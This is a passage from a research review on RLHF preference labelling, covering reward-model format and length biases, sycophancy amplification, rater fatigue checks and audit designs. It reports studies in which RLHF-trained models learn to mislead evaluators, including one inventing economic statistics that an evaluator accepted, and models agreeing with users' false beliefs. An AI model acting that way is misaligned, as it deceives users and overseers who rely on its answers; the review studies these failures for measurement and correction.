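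All of these flips were artificial, and Wu did not measure how many real preference labels are wrong. The "clean" condition contains errors too. Wu cites agreement of about 63% between researchers and raters on HH-RLHF, and infers that 10–15% of the labels are noise. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%, though some of the disagreement surely reflects taste. Most of the flips were random, so the experiment is better evidence about guessing than about a shortcut that many raters share.

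### A few hundred biased pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a reward model learns a consistent bias. They are a different group from the one that studied diverging preferences. They started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every example that contained the format they were testing. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in that format, always marking the formatted version as better. After training, they used the reward model to score 200 pairs of the same kind and counted how often the formatted version scored higher.

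| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold text wins | Lists win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

If the percentages refer to all 71,600 pairs, 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% about 500. So few pairs can matter because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the value of a list depends on how often lists win when only one answer has a list, not on the size of the whole dataset. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had removed the other examples with lists, so the added pairs supplied nearly all the evidence about lists, and the answer with the list won in every added pair.

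Real raters are less consistent, and their data contain many pairs in which the formatted answer loses. The experiment therefore shows how easily a reward model can learn a format bias, but not how strong a bias ordinary labels produce. It is still a reason to worry about rare features, because if only a few hundred pairs in a dataset differ in emoji use, a few raters' tastes could determine how the reward model scores emojis.

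Zhang, Xiong and colleagues next used the biased reward models to train Llama-3-8B-it, an open model from Meta. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and they trained it with DPO on the best- and worst-scoring ones. The model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and this training made it use more. The researchers argue that this happened because it is usually easier to raise a score by adding formatting than by improving the content.

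They also compared the formats of preferred and rejected answers in existing data. In votes from the Arena site, bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Bold text seems to influence GPT-4's choices more than people's, though the two datasets contain different answers, and better models may simply use more bold text.

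### Do reward models go further than people?

A fairer comparison would show people and reward models the same pairs of answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. Both answers in a pair were therefore the model's rewrites, and they differed as little as possible otherwise. Three people judged each pair, and the majority counted as the human preference.

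On average, four public reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with being chosen by people and +0.36 with being chosen by the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences, but this understates the difference, because people slightly preferred less of the features while the models preferred more.

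The 39.4% needs more care. A majority of three people is itself unreliable. If each person prefers the plainer version 60% of the time, the majority will prefer it only 65% of the time, and a reward model that always chose the plainer version would still be "wrong" on 35% of pairs. The results for individual features are more informative:

- For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Noise in the human votes would not push disagreement above 50%, so the models really did have different preferences.
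- For structure, they disagreed on only about 15%. The models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people usually did too.
- For sycophancy, people and reward models chose the agreeable answer about equally often overall, although they often differed on which pairs.
- For length, the models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time and differed from people substantially.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the training data shared by all four reward models. The preferred answer was the structured one in 65.5% of cases where only one answer was structured, and the one with jargon in 54.4% of cases where only one used jargon.

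The jump from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% in the models could happen even if the models don't exaggerate people's preference for structure. A reward model gives the same pair the same scores every time. If it had learned that structure adds exactly $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, or 0.64, to an answer's score, it would choose the structured answer 100% of the time when the answers were otherwise identical. To show exaggeration, researchers would need to compare the size of the score gap with how often people choose the structured answer.

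Jargon is harder to explain in this way, because people and models differed in the direction of their preference. A likely reason is that technical terms often appear in more expert answers. Raters who choose those answers for their content produce labels that favour jargon, and the reward model may learn to reward the jargon itself, a shortcut that no rater used. A preference for length can arise in the same way if raters choose longer answers because they contain more information.

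### Sources other than raters

Reward models may pick up shortcuts even without human labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to preferences from Gemma, an open Google model, which judged answers by a written set of principles. The reward model gave extra credit for sycophancy, although the principles explicitly discourage it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet to judge their pairs, the models also favoured sycophantic answers, choosing them about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

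These results show that replacing raters with an AI judge does not guarantee cleaner labels. Human raters may still be responsible, however, because the AI judges may have learned their preferences from earlier human labels.

A language model can also become more agreeable without a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained five models to imitate conversations in a warmer style, using no preference labels. The models then affirmed users' false beliefs about 40% more often. A model's sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that its raters rewarded sycophancy.

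### How training enlarges a small preference

Training a language model on a reward model's scores can amplify a preference in the reward model, whatever its source. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) as finding that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain mathematically when this amplification happens, using agreement with a user's false belief as their example.

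Suppose that a language model agrees with a false belief with probability $p$ before training. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over answers that agree and $m_0$ the average over answers that correct the user. The rate of agreement then changes by

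$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the model agrees 30% of the time at first, and every agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher, agreement rises to 39% at a $\lambda$ of 1 and to 96% at a $\lambda$ of 0.1. A 60% preference among raters produces this gap of 0.41, so a modest shared bias can become almost universal behaviour if the penalty is weak.

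When a model almost never agrees with false beliefs, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely safe from amplification. That conclusion holds under light training but less well under heavy training. With the same gap and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, a model that agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing 37% of the time.

### Which raters' preferences produce the gap?

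Shapira and colleagues trace the score gap to pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels, the average score gap has the same sign as the average of $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ over those pairs, where $P$ is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer.

This average can differ from a simple count of wins. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 5% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. The agreeing answer is the favourite in 90% of pairs, but the average is

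$$\frac{9 \times 0.20 - 2.94}{10} = -0.11$$

so the reward model favours correction on average. A few mistakes that raters reject firmly can outweigh a mild preference for agreement elsewhere.

Heavy training can undo that protection because its result depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on the average. For example, half of a model's answers might agree with the user. Most of these score 0, but one in 20 is unusually persuasive and scores 3. The other half correct the user, and all of them score 0.3. The correcting answers have the higher average score, and picking the better-scoring of two answers cuts agreement from 50% to 27.5%. Picking the best of 64 raises it to 80%, because a batch that large usually includes a persuasive answer. A developer who tested only light optimisation would see the problem shrink.

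Balancing the political opinions in a dataset would not remove this kind of bias, because raters could favour agreement with users on both sides of a question, and the reward model would learn to reward agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement either because they prefer a supportive answer even if they do not share the belief, or because they share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second reason should be more common when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, so Shapira and colleagues predict more sycophancy from data collected that way, but they do not test this.

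To test how often the gap occurs, they took factual questions, added a false suggestion from the user, and had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the suggestion and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models gave the correcting answers a higher average score on most prompts, but scored the agreeing answers higher on roughly 30–40%.

Shapira and colleagues then separated the two kinds of prompt and applied best-of-N selection to answers from another model. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on the prompts where scores favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the mathematics predicts. This is good evidence that the scores determine the direction of the change. The experiment used no human labels, so it provides no evidence about raters, and the link from raters' bias to the score gap remains a theoretical result that assumes unlimited data. The formula for training also assumes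 perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates.

### Higher approval without better answers

If a trained model exploits shortcuts that people share, people should approve of its answers more even though the answers are no more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in two tasks with known correct answers.

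In the first task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a general reward model, based on votes from the Arena site, and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. For both tasks, evaluators judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. The 35 evaluators for question answering had three minutes per item, and the ten for programming had ten minutes. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

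| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase did not come from the model failing different questions.

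Evaluators did not seem to try less hard after the models were trained. In question answering they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540). The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In one case it invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

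The three-minute time limit probably made a large difference. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words. At the pace of the PreferRead raters, evaluators could read about 550 words in that time, so they could check only a small part of each passage. Their error rate was above 40% even before training. The results apply to people who have to judge mostly by how an argument sounds. Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators with more time.

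### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the question-answering result comes largely from faults in the training setup. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before it was given to the model. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for how plausible it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

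They then repeated the experiment for the general reward model with full passages and a newer language model that could handle them, and let that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the pattern of rising scores with falling accuracy disappeared. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though the pattern did not return.

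The model therefore could not learn the right answers because of the missing text, but the misleading pattern must have vanished at least partly because of the newer model or the added reasoning.

Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators cannot check everything either. That fairly describes a rater who judges an argument without reading the source, but the original paper presents its setup as standard RLHF and does not mention these limits. Its question-answering result is better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its judge can check the facts than of what RLHF normally does. Wen and colleagues' own control supports this reading, since training on true correctness produced more correct answers and misled people far less often.

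The replication by Chandna and colleagues is also limited, because it reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly the original experiment shows it.

The programming result has fewer known faults. Roughly a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model. The programs that evaluators wrongly accepted often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while having fewer helper functions and more complicated logic.

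However, that model's training used no human labels. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's results correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to exploit a shortcut that evaluators use, but the researchers wrote that shortcut into the reward themselves.

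## How can fatigue and shortcuts be detected during labelling?

Raters who share a shortcut tend to agree with each other, so measuring agreement, a common check on preference labels, can miss the shortcut. If two raters always choose the longer answer, they agree on every pair, and a third who reads carefully and sometimes chooses the shorter answer will look like the unreliable one.

### What agreement leaves out

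The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters' agreement with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each used the labels at the same rates but ignored the items. Two raters who each choose Response 1 half the time would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so agreement on 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. On a scale with several steps, quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings.

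Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels in HelpSteer2-Preference. It rose to 0.843 after they applied their rule that an item's three closest labels must span no more than two points, and to 0.878 after they also dropped items whose labels averaged zero. They take the final figure as a sign of good reliability.

However, this kind of filtering would produce a high kappa even from random labels. Suppose three raters each pick one of the six preference options at random for every item, so their kappa is zero. If we keep only the items on which their choices span two points or less, 60 of the 216 possible combinations remain. In those combinations, the average squared difference between two raters is 1.47, while independent raters with the same label rates would differ by 8.6. Kappa is then $1 - 1.47/8.6$, or 0.83. Also dropping the items that average zero raises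 it to 0.86.

The raw figure of 0.489 shows that the HelpSteer2-Preference raters were not guessing. The rise to 0.843 shows only that the remaining labels are consistent with each other, which the procedure guarantees, not that they are valid. An item also passes the rule more easily when it has more raters. With five usable labels, the rule never discards an item, because at least three labels must fall on the same side of the scale, and each side is only two points wide.

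Kappa can also be low for good labelling when nearly all the labels are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a model should use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one type of judgement. The agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.01. The annotators may have been careful, but there were too few exceptions to show whether they could recognise one.

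Bad labels are also difficult to find after training. Wu could detect even 10% of randomly flipped labels from reward models' scores, but the methods needed several trained models or a reference known to be clean. Developers rarely have either, so it makes sense to check while raters are still working.

### Eight checks

| Check | Can reveal | Cannot reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeats | How often a rater changes her choice | A shortcut she uses every time | One extra label per repeat |
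| Same content with a different length or tone | Whether the feature itself affects choices | Whether the preference is a taste or a shortcut | Writing and checking the versions |
| Errors planted late in an answer | Whether raters miss problems near the end | Whether they could have spotted the error at all, unless some errors come early | Writing the errors and discarding the labels |
| Runs of identical labels | Picking the same side without reading | Shortcuts that depend on the text | Almost nothing |
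| Response times | Labels given too fast for anyone to have read the answers | Whether a slow rater was careful | Almost nothing, if the software records breaks |
| Reading traces | Which passages a rater looked at | Whether she understood or checked them | Special software, slower work and loss of privacy |
| Attention checks | Raters who read almost nothing | Skimming | A few labels per rater |
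| Swapped choices | Whether a rater notices that the recorded choice is wrong | How carefully she chose | Deceiving her |

Few researchers have tested these checks on preference raters, and those who did mostly looked at whether a check predicts agreement, which is an imperfect measure.

### Hidden repeats

Companies often ask an expert to check a sample of a rater's labels. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this works poorly for preferences, because a careful rater may disagree with the expert over taste. They propose checking each rater's labels against her own other labels instead, and analyse when this requires fewer labels.

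A simplified calculation shows how repeated items can reveal guessing with fewer checks than expert comparisons. Suppose a careful rater repeats her own choice 80% of the time and matches an expert 70% of the time, then starts guessing on a fifth of her labels. She now repeats her choice only 69% of the time, because both judgements are careful in only 64% of the repeats. She still matches the expert 66% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a team would need about 250 repeats before it and another 250 after, or about 2,100 expert checks before it and another 2,100 after.

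This calculation uses Liu and colleagues' assumption that a careless rater chooses at random. A rater who always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Liu and colleagues also study bonuses based on monitoring results, and a rater could earn a bonus for consistency by following that rule. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks also cannot identify someone who misunderstands a criterion in the same way every time.

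A rater who sees a pair again too soon may remember it and copy her earlier choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a three-day gap between repeats, which makes this less likely than a one-hour gap would but also makes it harder to study changes within a session.

Repeats take a lot of time when the answers are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to make a simple choice between two answers, so 100 repeats would take almost 12 hours. The questions were deliberately difficult, so ordinary pairs may take less time.

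### Matched pairs and planted errors

The two answers in a matched pair have the same content but differ in one feature, such as headings or a hedge like "I think". Length is harder to isolate because extra words either add information or pad the answer.

Matched pairs are good for measuring a preference for a feature but may fail to detect fatigue. In the effort model, the only effect of trying less is that a rater misses more of the difference in quality. Two answers with the same content don't differ in quality, so she makes the same choices whether she is tired or rested. To detect a loss of effort, the team needs pairs in which the better answer looks worse.

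A labelling team can use planted errors to test whether raters read whole answers. The team adds a false statement to a correct answer and pairs it with a plainer answer that is correct. Half of the raters see the false statement in the first paragraph and half see it in the last. If 80% reject the answer when the error comes early and 50% when it comes late, the 30-point gap is due to position, because subject knowledge should be the same in both groups. If the gap grows from 10 points in the first hour of work to 30 in the fourth, raters are probably reading less of each answer as they tire.

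This check follows from the finding that raters skip the ends of answers, though none of the studies covered here has tried it on preference raters. De Langis and colleagues suggest a milder version that asks raters comprehension questions about the later part of an answer, but they did not test it. Both checks could change the behaviour they are meant to measure, because raters who expect a test may read more carefully.

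### Runs of labels and attention checks

Runs of identical labels are easier to interpret in preference work than in the tweet study, where a change in the mix of tweets could lengthen them. If the software shows the two responses in random order, a rater who judges the text should choose Response 1 about half the time, and their runs should average two labels.

Fairly long runs still happen by chance. In 200 such labels, we would expect about six runs of five or more, and roughly half of all careful raters would have a run of eight or more. Only about one in 20 would have a run of 12 or more, so a run that long is a reasonable trigger for checking a rater's work. But a rater who always chooses the longer answer will have normal runs, because the longer answer appears on each side equally often.

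Attention checks also mainly catch extreme cases. A typical check pairs a sensible answer with an irrelevant one, and a rater who reads only the first sentence of each will pass. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) for failed attention checks, missing answers or other abnormal behaviour, but does not report how many failed the checks.

*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, used both attention checks and a comparison with expert scores. Annotators who repeatedly failed the attention checks left the task, and others redid their work. For the comparison, a more expert team independently scored 210 of the model answers that in-house raters scored, and the raters matched the experts 91% of the time on average. Comparing scores in this way can reveal misunderstandings that attention checks would miss. But it can penalise raters whose tastes differ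 from the experts', and it cannot reveal a shortcut that the experts share.

### Response times

Response times can identify labels given too quickly for the rater to have read the answers. Some researchers hope response times can also show how strong a preference is, because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a set amount, $a$. The evidence accumulates at an average rate $r$, the difference in value between the options. The probability of choosing the more valuable option and the average decision time are

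$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \text{time} = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of $2ar$. If $a$ stays the same, the second formula gives these decision times:

| Rate of choosing the preferred answer | Decision time compared with an even split |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 94% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 99% | 43% |

Times are therefore most informative about very clear preferences and do little to distinguish a toss-up from a 70% preference. If a rater reads for five minutes and then decides in about 20 seconds, those two cases differ by only about one second, which small variations in reading speed would hide. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that in language tasks, the time spent taking in the options may depend on the text. Their tests used synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including preferences between images. *In-Context Reward Adaptation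 for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that response times can help a reward model adapt to new people when choices alone cannot, but its proof relies on the same kind of decision model.

Fatigue makes response times even harder to interpret. A tired rater may settle for less evidence, which means a smaller $a$. With $r$ at 0.5, reducing $a$ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the decision time by about 73% and lowers the rate of choosing the preferred answer from 73% to 62%. A fast label can therefore come from a strong preference or a hurried rater, so a developer who gives fast labels more weight could be giving extra weight to careless ones.

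Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compared response times with other ways of estimating preference strength, using real preference labels from MultiPref. They trained reward models to give larger score gaps to pairs with stronger preferences. For response times, they compared labels only within the same rater, since some people are always faster than others, and grouped the pairs by length.

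Response times were not a useful signal of how strong a preference was. Agreement between the four raters worked much better, and using it raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer test of reward models, by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Using raters' own statements about whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could be chance. With simulated response times, the method matched ordinary training using 61–83% of the data, so it can benefit from response times when they are informative.

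Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's extra questions about preference strength, separate categories and reasons obscured how long raters spent choosing. That is plausible, and a simpler task might give a better result. For now, the most direct test on preference labels for text does not support using response times to measure preference strength. The test did not cover whether very fast labels are careless, so response times could still be useful for detecting carelessness.

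Response times also need careful cleaning. The text-span study removed times far from the median so that breaks and distractions would not distort its averages. That makes sense for estimating costs, but someone studying fatigue should keep those times in the data to see when breaks happened.

### Reading traces

A reading trace, which records what a rater looked at, may be a poor way to pick out bad labels. In PreferRead, the share of words read did not predict agreement. The path through the text was more informative, as raters who agreed had more often returned to something they had read, while those who disagreed had more often gone back and forth between the answers. De Langis and colleagues suggest using such patterns to flag labels given with low confidence. A flagged rater may simply have had a difficult pair, so a flag justifies getting a second opinion rather than penalising the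 rater.

The tracking also slows raters down, so De Langis and colleagues recommend paying them more. They also warn that behavioural data can reveal who someone is. Recording only whether the end of each answer appeared on the screen would be simpler and less intrusive. It would identify raters who never saw the end, but not those who had it on screen and didn't read it.

### Should a company swap raters' choices?

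Swapping a rater's choice and asking her to explain it is probably the least useful check for assessing individuals. Most people in Wu's experiment missed every swap, so failing the test hardly distinguishes one rater from another. The reasons people wrote for undetected swaps also did not differ in length or timing from their ordinary reasons, so a team could not use either measure to find false explanations in its records.

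Another objection is that Wu's study deceived its participants. They had consented to take part in a study and were paid regardless of how they performed. Afterwards they read a full explanation and could withdraw their data, but nobody did. Wu describes the risk as minimal and the deception as standard in this kind of research.

Those safeguards are harder to reproduce at work. A rater who depends on the job for income may not feel free to refuse, and may reasonably fear that missing a swap will count against her. Fully explaining the swap afterwards would also make her suspicious of the labelling software from then on. Hidden repeats and planted errors also involve concealment, but a company can tell raters in advance that some items are tests, whereas a swap requires telling the rater that she chose an answer she had rejected.

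Swaps could also damage the data. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people carried a swapped preference into later choices, so a rater who has defended the wrong answer might judge later pairs differently. A team that wants to study swaps could avoid most of these problems by running a separate study with volunteers and keeping all of its labels out of training.

### An audit that a team could run

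No single check separates fatigue, shortcuts and taste, but a team could combine several in one audit:

- Shuffle the pairs for each rater, and randomly choose which answer comes first.
- Record the rater, the time of each label, the start of each session, all breaks and the version of the guidelines. Keep the guidelines unchanged during the audit.
- Vary the timing of breaks at random within normal working conditions, so that some raters are rested while others at the same stage of the campaign are not.
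- Repeat some pairs on different days. Place both judgements early in a session for some pairs and late in a session for others.
- Ask a separate panel to judge quality with no time limit, checking the facts and working from versions without formatting.

The team then fits a regression to the choices:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = c + (\beta_1 + \beta_2 t)\,Q + (\beta_3 + \beta_4 t)\,S$$

$P$ is the probability that the rater chooses the first answer, and $c$ allows for a tendency to favour one position. $Q$ is the first answer's advantage in quality according to the panel, $S$ is its advantage in a surface feature such as length, and $t$ is the number of hours since the rater's last break. $\beta_2$ and $\beta_4$ show how the weights of quality and the surface feature change with $t$.

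Suppose a rested rater gives quality a weight of 1.5 and appearance a weight of 0.5. The table shows what might happen after four hours.

| Rater | Chooses the better answer when it looks worse | Chooses the better answer when it looks better | Chooses the better-looking answer when quality is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, or tired with a constant taste | 73% | 88% | 62% |
| Notices less quality (its weight halves) | 56% | 78% | 62% |
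| Relies more on appearance (its weight doubles) | 62% | 92% | 73% |
| Guesses more (both weights halve) | 62% | 73% | 56% |

The ratio of the appearance weight to the quality weight is the clearest guide. In the second and third rows, it rises from one third to two thirds. A ratio that rises with time on task and falls after a break would indicate fatigue-driven shortcuts. If a rater only guesses more, both weights shrink and the ratio stays the same.

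A constant taste would also keep both weights stable and the ratio unchanged, as would a shortcut that a rater uses from the first item of the day. Planted errors could be used to tell the two apart, because a rater who uses the shortcut should miss more of them in longer or better-formatted answers even when rested.

Raters who tire quickly may stop early, leaving mostly people with more stamina in the late data. This would make fatigue look smaller than it is, so the analysis should compare each rater's late labels with her own early ones. The panel may also share the raters' taste for longer answers. Its quality scores would then partly reflect length, and the regression would underestimate how much length affects the raters' choices.

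### How many repeats are enough?

Suppose raters repeat 70% of their choices early in a session and the team wants to detect a fall to 65% later on. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number of repeats in each period is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30 + 0.65\times0.35)}{(0.70-0.65)^2} \approx 1{,}370$$

The 2,740 repeats in the two periods would take about 320 hours of work at 419 seconds each. Detecting a fall to 60% would require only about 350 repeats per period.

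The figure of 1,370 is right only if the repeats are independent, but repeats from the same rater tend to be alike. Multiplying it by $1+(m-1)\rho$, the formula Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use for clustered labels, gives a rough correction. Here $m$ is the number of repeats per rater and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If 50 raters each judge about 27 repeats per period and $\rho$ is 0.05, the team needs about 2.3 times as many repeats, or 3,200 per period.

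Those extra repeats have to come from more raters, about 116 instead of 50, because with 50 raters and this correlation, even an unlimited number of repeats carries only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The correction is too strict if the same people work in both periods, since stable differences between raters then cancel out. It then only needs to account for how much the decline varies between raters, which a small pilot could estimate.

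Repeated pairs are also a less direct test than pairs in which the better answer looks worse. In the example above, a rater who notices less quality goes from choosing the better answer 73% of the time to 56%. A team could detect that drop with about 120 such pairs per period. If the same pairs were repeated, the share on which she made the same choice both times would fall from 61% to 51%, and detecting that would take about 390 repeats.

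### What public datasets leave out

Nobody can run this audit in full on the usual public datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets lack repeated items, reworded versions of the same item and the timing data needed to study stability. These datasets usually lack records of breaks and workload too.

Some datasets support part of the audit. MultiPref covers 227 crowd workers and records who gave each label and how long it took. Researchers could use it to compare how much individual raters favour longer answers, but to study fatigue they would also need to know the order of each person's labels and when they took breaks. PreferRead has detailed reading traces, but its sessions were too short to show the effects of labelling for several hours.

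Developers could make future datasets more useful by publishing each rater's original labels under a pseudonym, along with the time since the rater's last break, the position of each answer and the version of the guidelines. If they release only the combined label, other researchers cannot check whether the raters drifted.

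## Which changes to labelling and training correct the problem?

The remedy depends on the cause. If raters miss more errors after four hours, a break may help. If they already choose the longer answer at the start of the day, rest won't help, and the developer has to change the task, correct the reward model or use a different judge.

Researchers have tested corrections to reward models on preference data. They have tried changes to the labelling task mostly on other kinds of work, if at all:

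| Change to the task | Closest test so far |
|---|---|
| Breaks | An attention task and short online jobs |
| Criteria stated before the choice | None, though one study varied the wording of the question |
| Separate ratings for correctness | A comparison of two groups of raters who judged model answers |
| Length-matched pairs | Pairs that an AI model wrote and another model labelled |
| Help with fact-checking | Single sentences from model answers |

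### Breaks and shorter sessions

The best evidence for breaks comes from *Self-Detrimental Avoidance of Rest* (Schubert and Wang, 2025). Schubert and Wang paid 832 online workers in South Africa to do a task that requires constant attention, in ten-minute segments. After two segments, the workers said whether they would rather work or rest during the third. The researchers then randomly assigned 95% of them to work or rest, regardless of their preference. Those who rested listened to a relaxing audio script and earned 23% more in the last two segments than those who had worked straight through, which made up for the segment they missed.

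Only 19% of the workers had wanted to rest. Those who did not get a break expected that one would have cut their total earnings by about 5%, but breaks raised total earnings by about 9% on average (a gain that probably includes a small payment for listening to the audio). A company that merely allows breaks may therefore find that few raters take them, especially if it pays per label.

Preference labelling would probably gain less than the 23%. Schubert and Wang chose a task on which performance falls quickly, and the later segments paid more, so any improvement after the break had a larger effect on earnings.

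Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested much shorter breaks with 270 workers. Some rated Wikipedia articles, some decided whether two database entries described the same thing, and some identified the subjects of images. They were given a short gambling game, a comic or no break. Rating articles is the task closest to preference labelling, and both breaks made people stay longer at it. By the usual reading of the regression, workers who saw the comic completed between four and five times as many ratings as those with no break. But in the image task, workers who got the game completed fewer than half as many items as those without it.

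Accuracy did not change significantly in any task. Longer stays could even make a set of labels worse if the extra labels come from people who would otherwise have stopped when they got tired.

Other evidence suggests that breaks improve how people feel more clearly than how they perform. *Give me a break!*, a 2022 meta-analysis of micro-breaks, found that they slightly increased energy and reduced fatigue. The average effect on performance was 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.37. There may also be little decline in quality to fix. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the quality of crowd workers' output stayed consistent for as long as they worked on a task, perhaps because they could stop whenever they liked, unlike raters on fixed shifts.

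A rough calculation shows how much guessing would justify regular breaks. Suppose a ten-minute break in every hour reduces the number of labels by a sixth, and a rater without breaks guesses on a share $g$ of pairs. For close pairs, $N$ of her labels carry about as much information as $N(1-g)^2$ careful ones. If the breaks stop all the guessing, they increase the total information when $(1-g)^2$ is below five sixths, or when $g$ is above about 9%. None of the studies covered here measures $g$ for preference raters or compares shorter sessions with longer ones.

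### Changing what raters have to decide

Wu recommends having raters state their criteria before they choose, but did not test any such procedure. A rater who has already written "accuracy first, then brevity" would find it harder to invent a criterion that suits the answer she likes. But she could still assume that the answer she likes is accurate. Stating criteria first might therefore improve the honesty of written reasons more than the quality of the labels.

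The wording of the question is easier to change. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question people answered, to bring their choices closer to a particular mathematical model of preference. Wu cites this work as evidence that simple changes in wording or display can shift preferences. Choices that fit a model are easier to learn from, but they are not necessarily better. For example, if a question led everyone to pick the longer answer, their choices would fit a very simple model.

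Asking raters about correctness separately may help, because Hosking and colleagues' raters seemed to penalise errors more when they had looked for them. But a rater's general impression of an answer may affect which errors she marks, so it may be better for one person to check each answer on its own, in plain text, and for a second person to compare the two answers with the confirmed errors marked. This would cost more, and the second person might reject a much better answer over a trivial slip. The developer would have to say how much an error should count, which raters decide for themselves in ordinary preference labelling.

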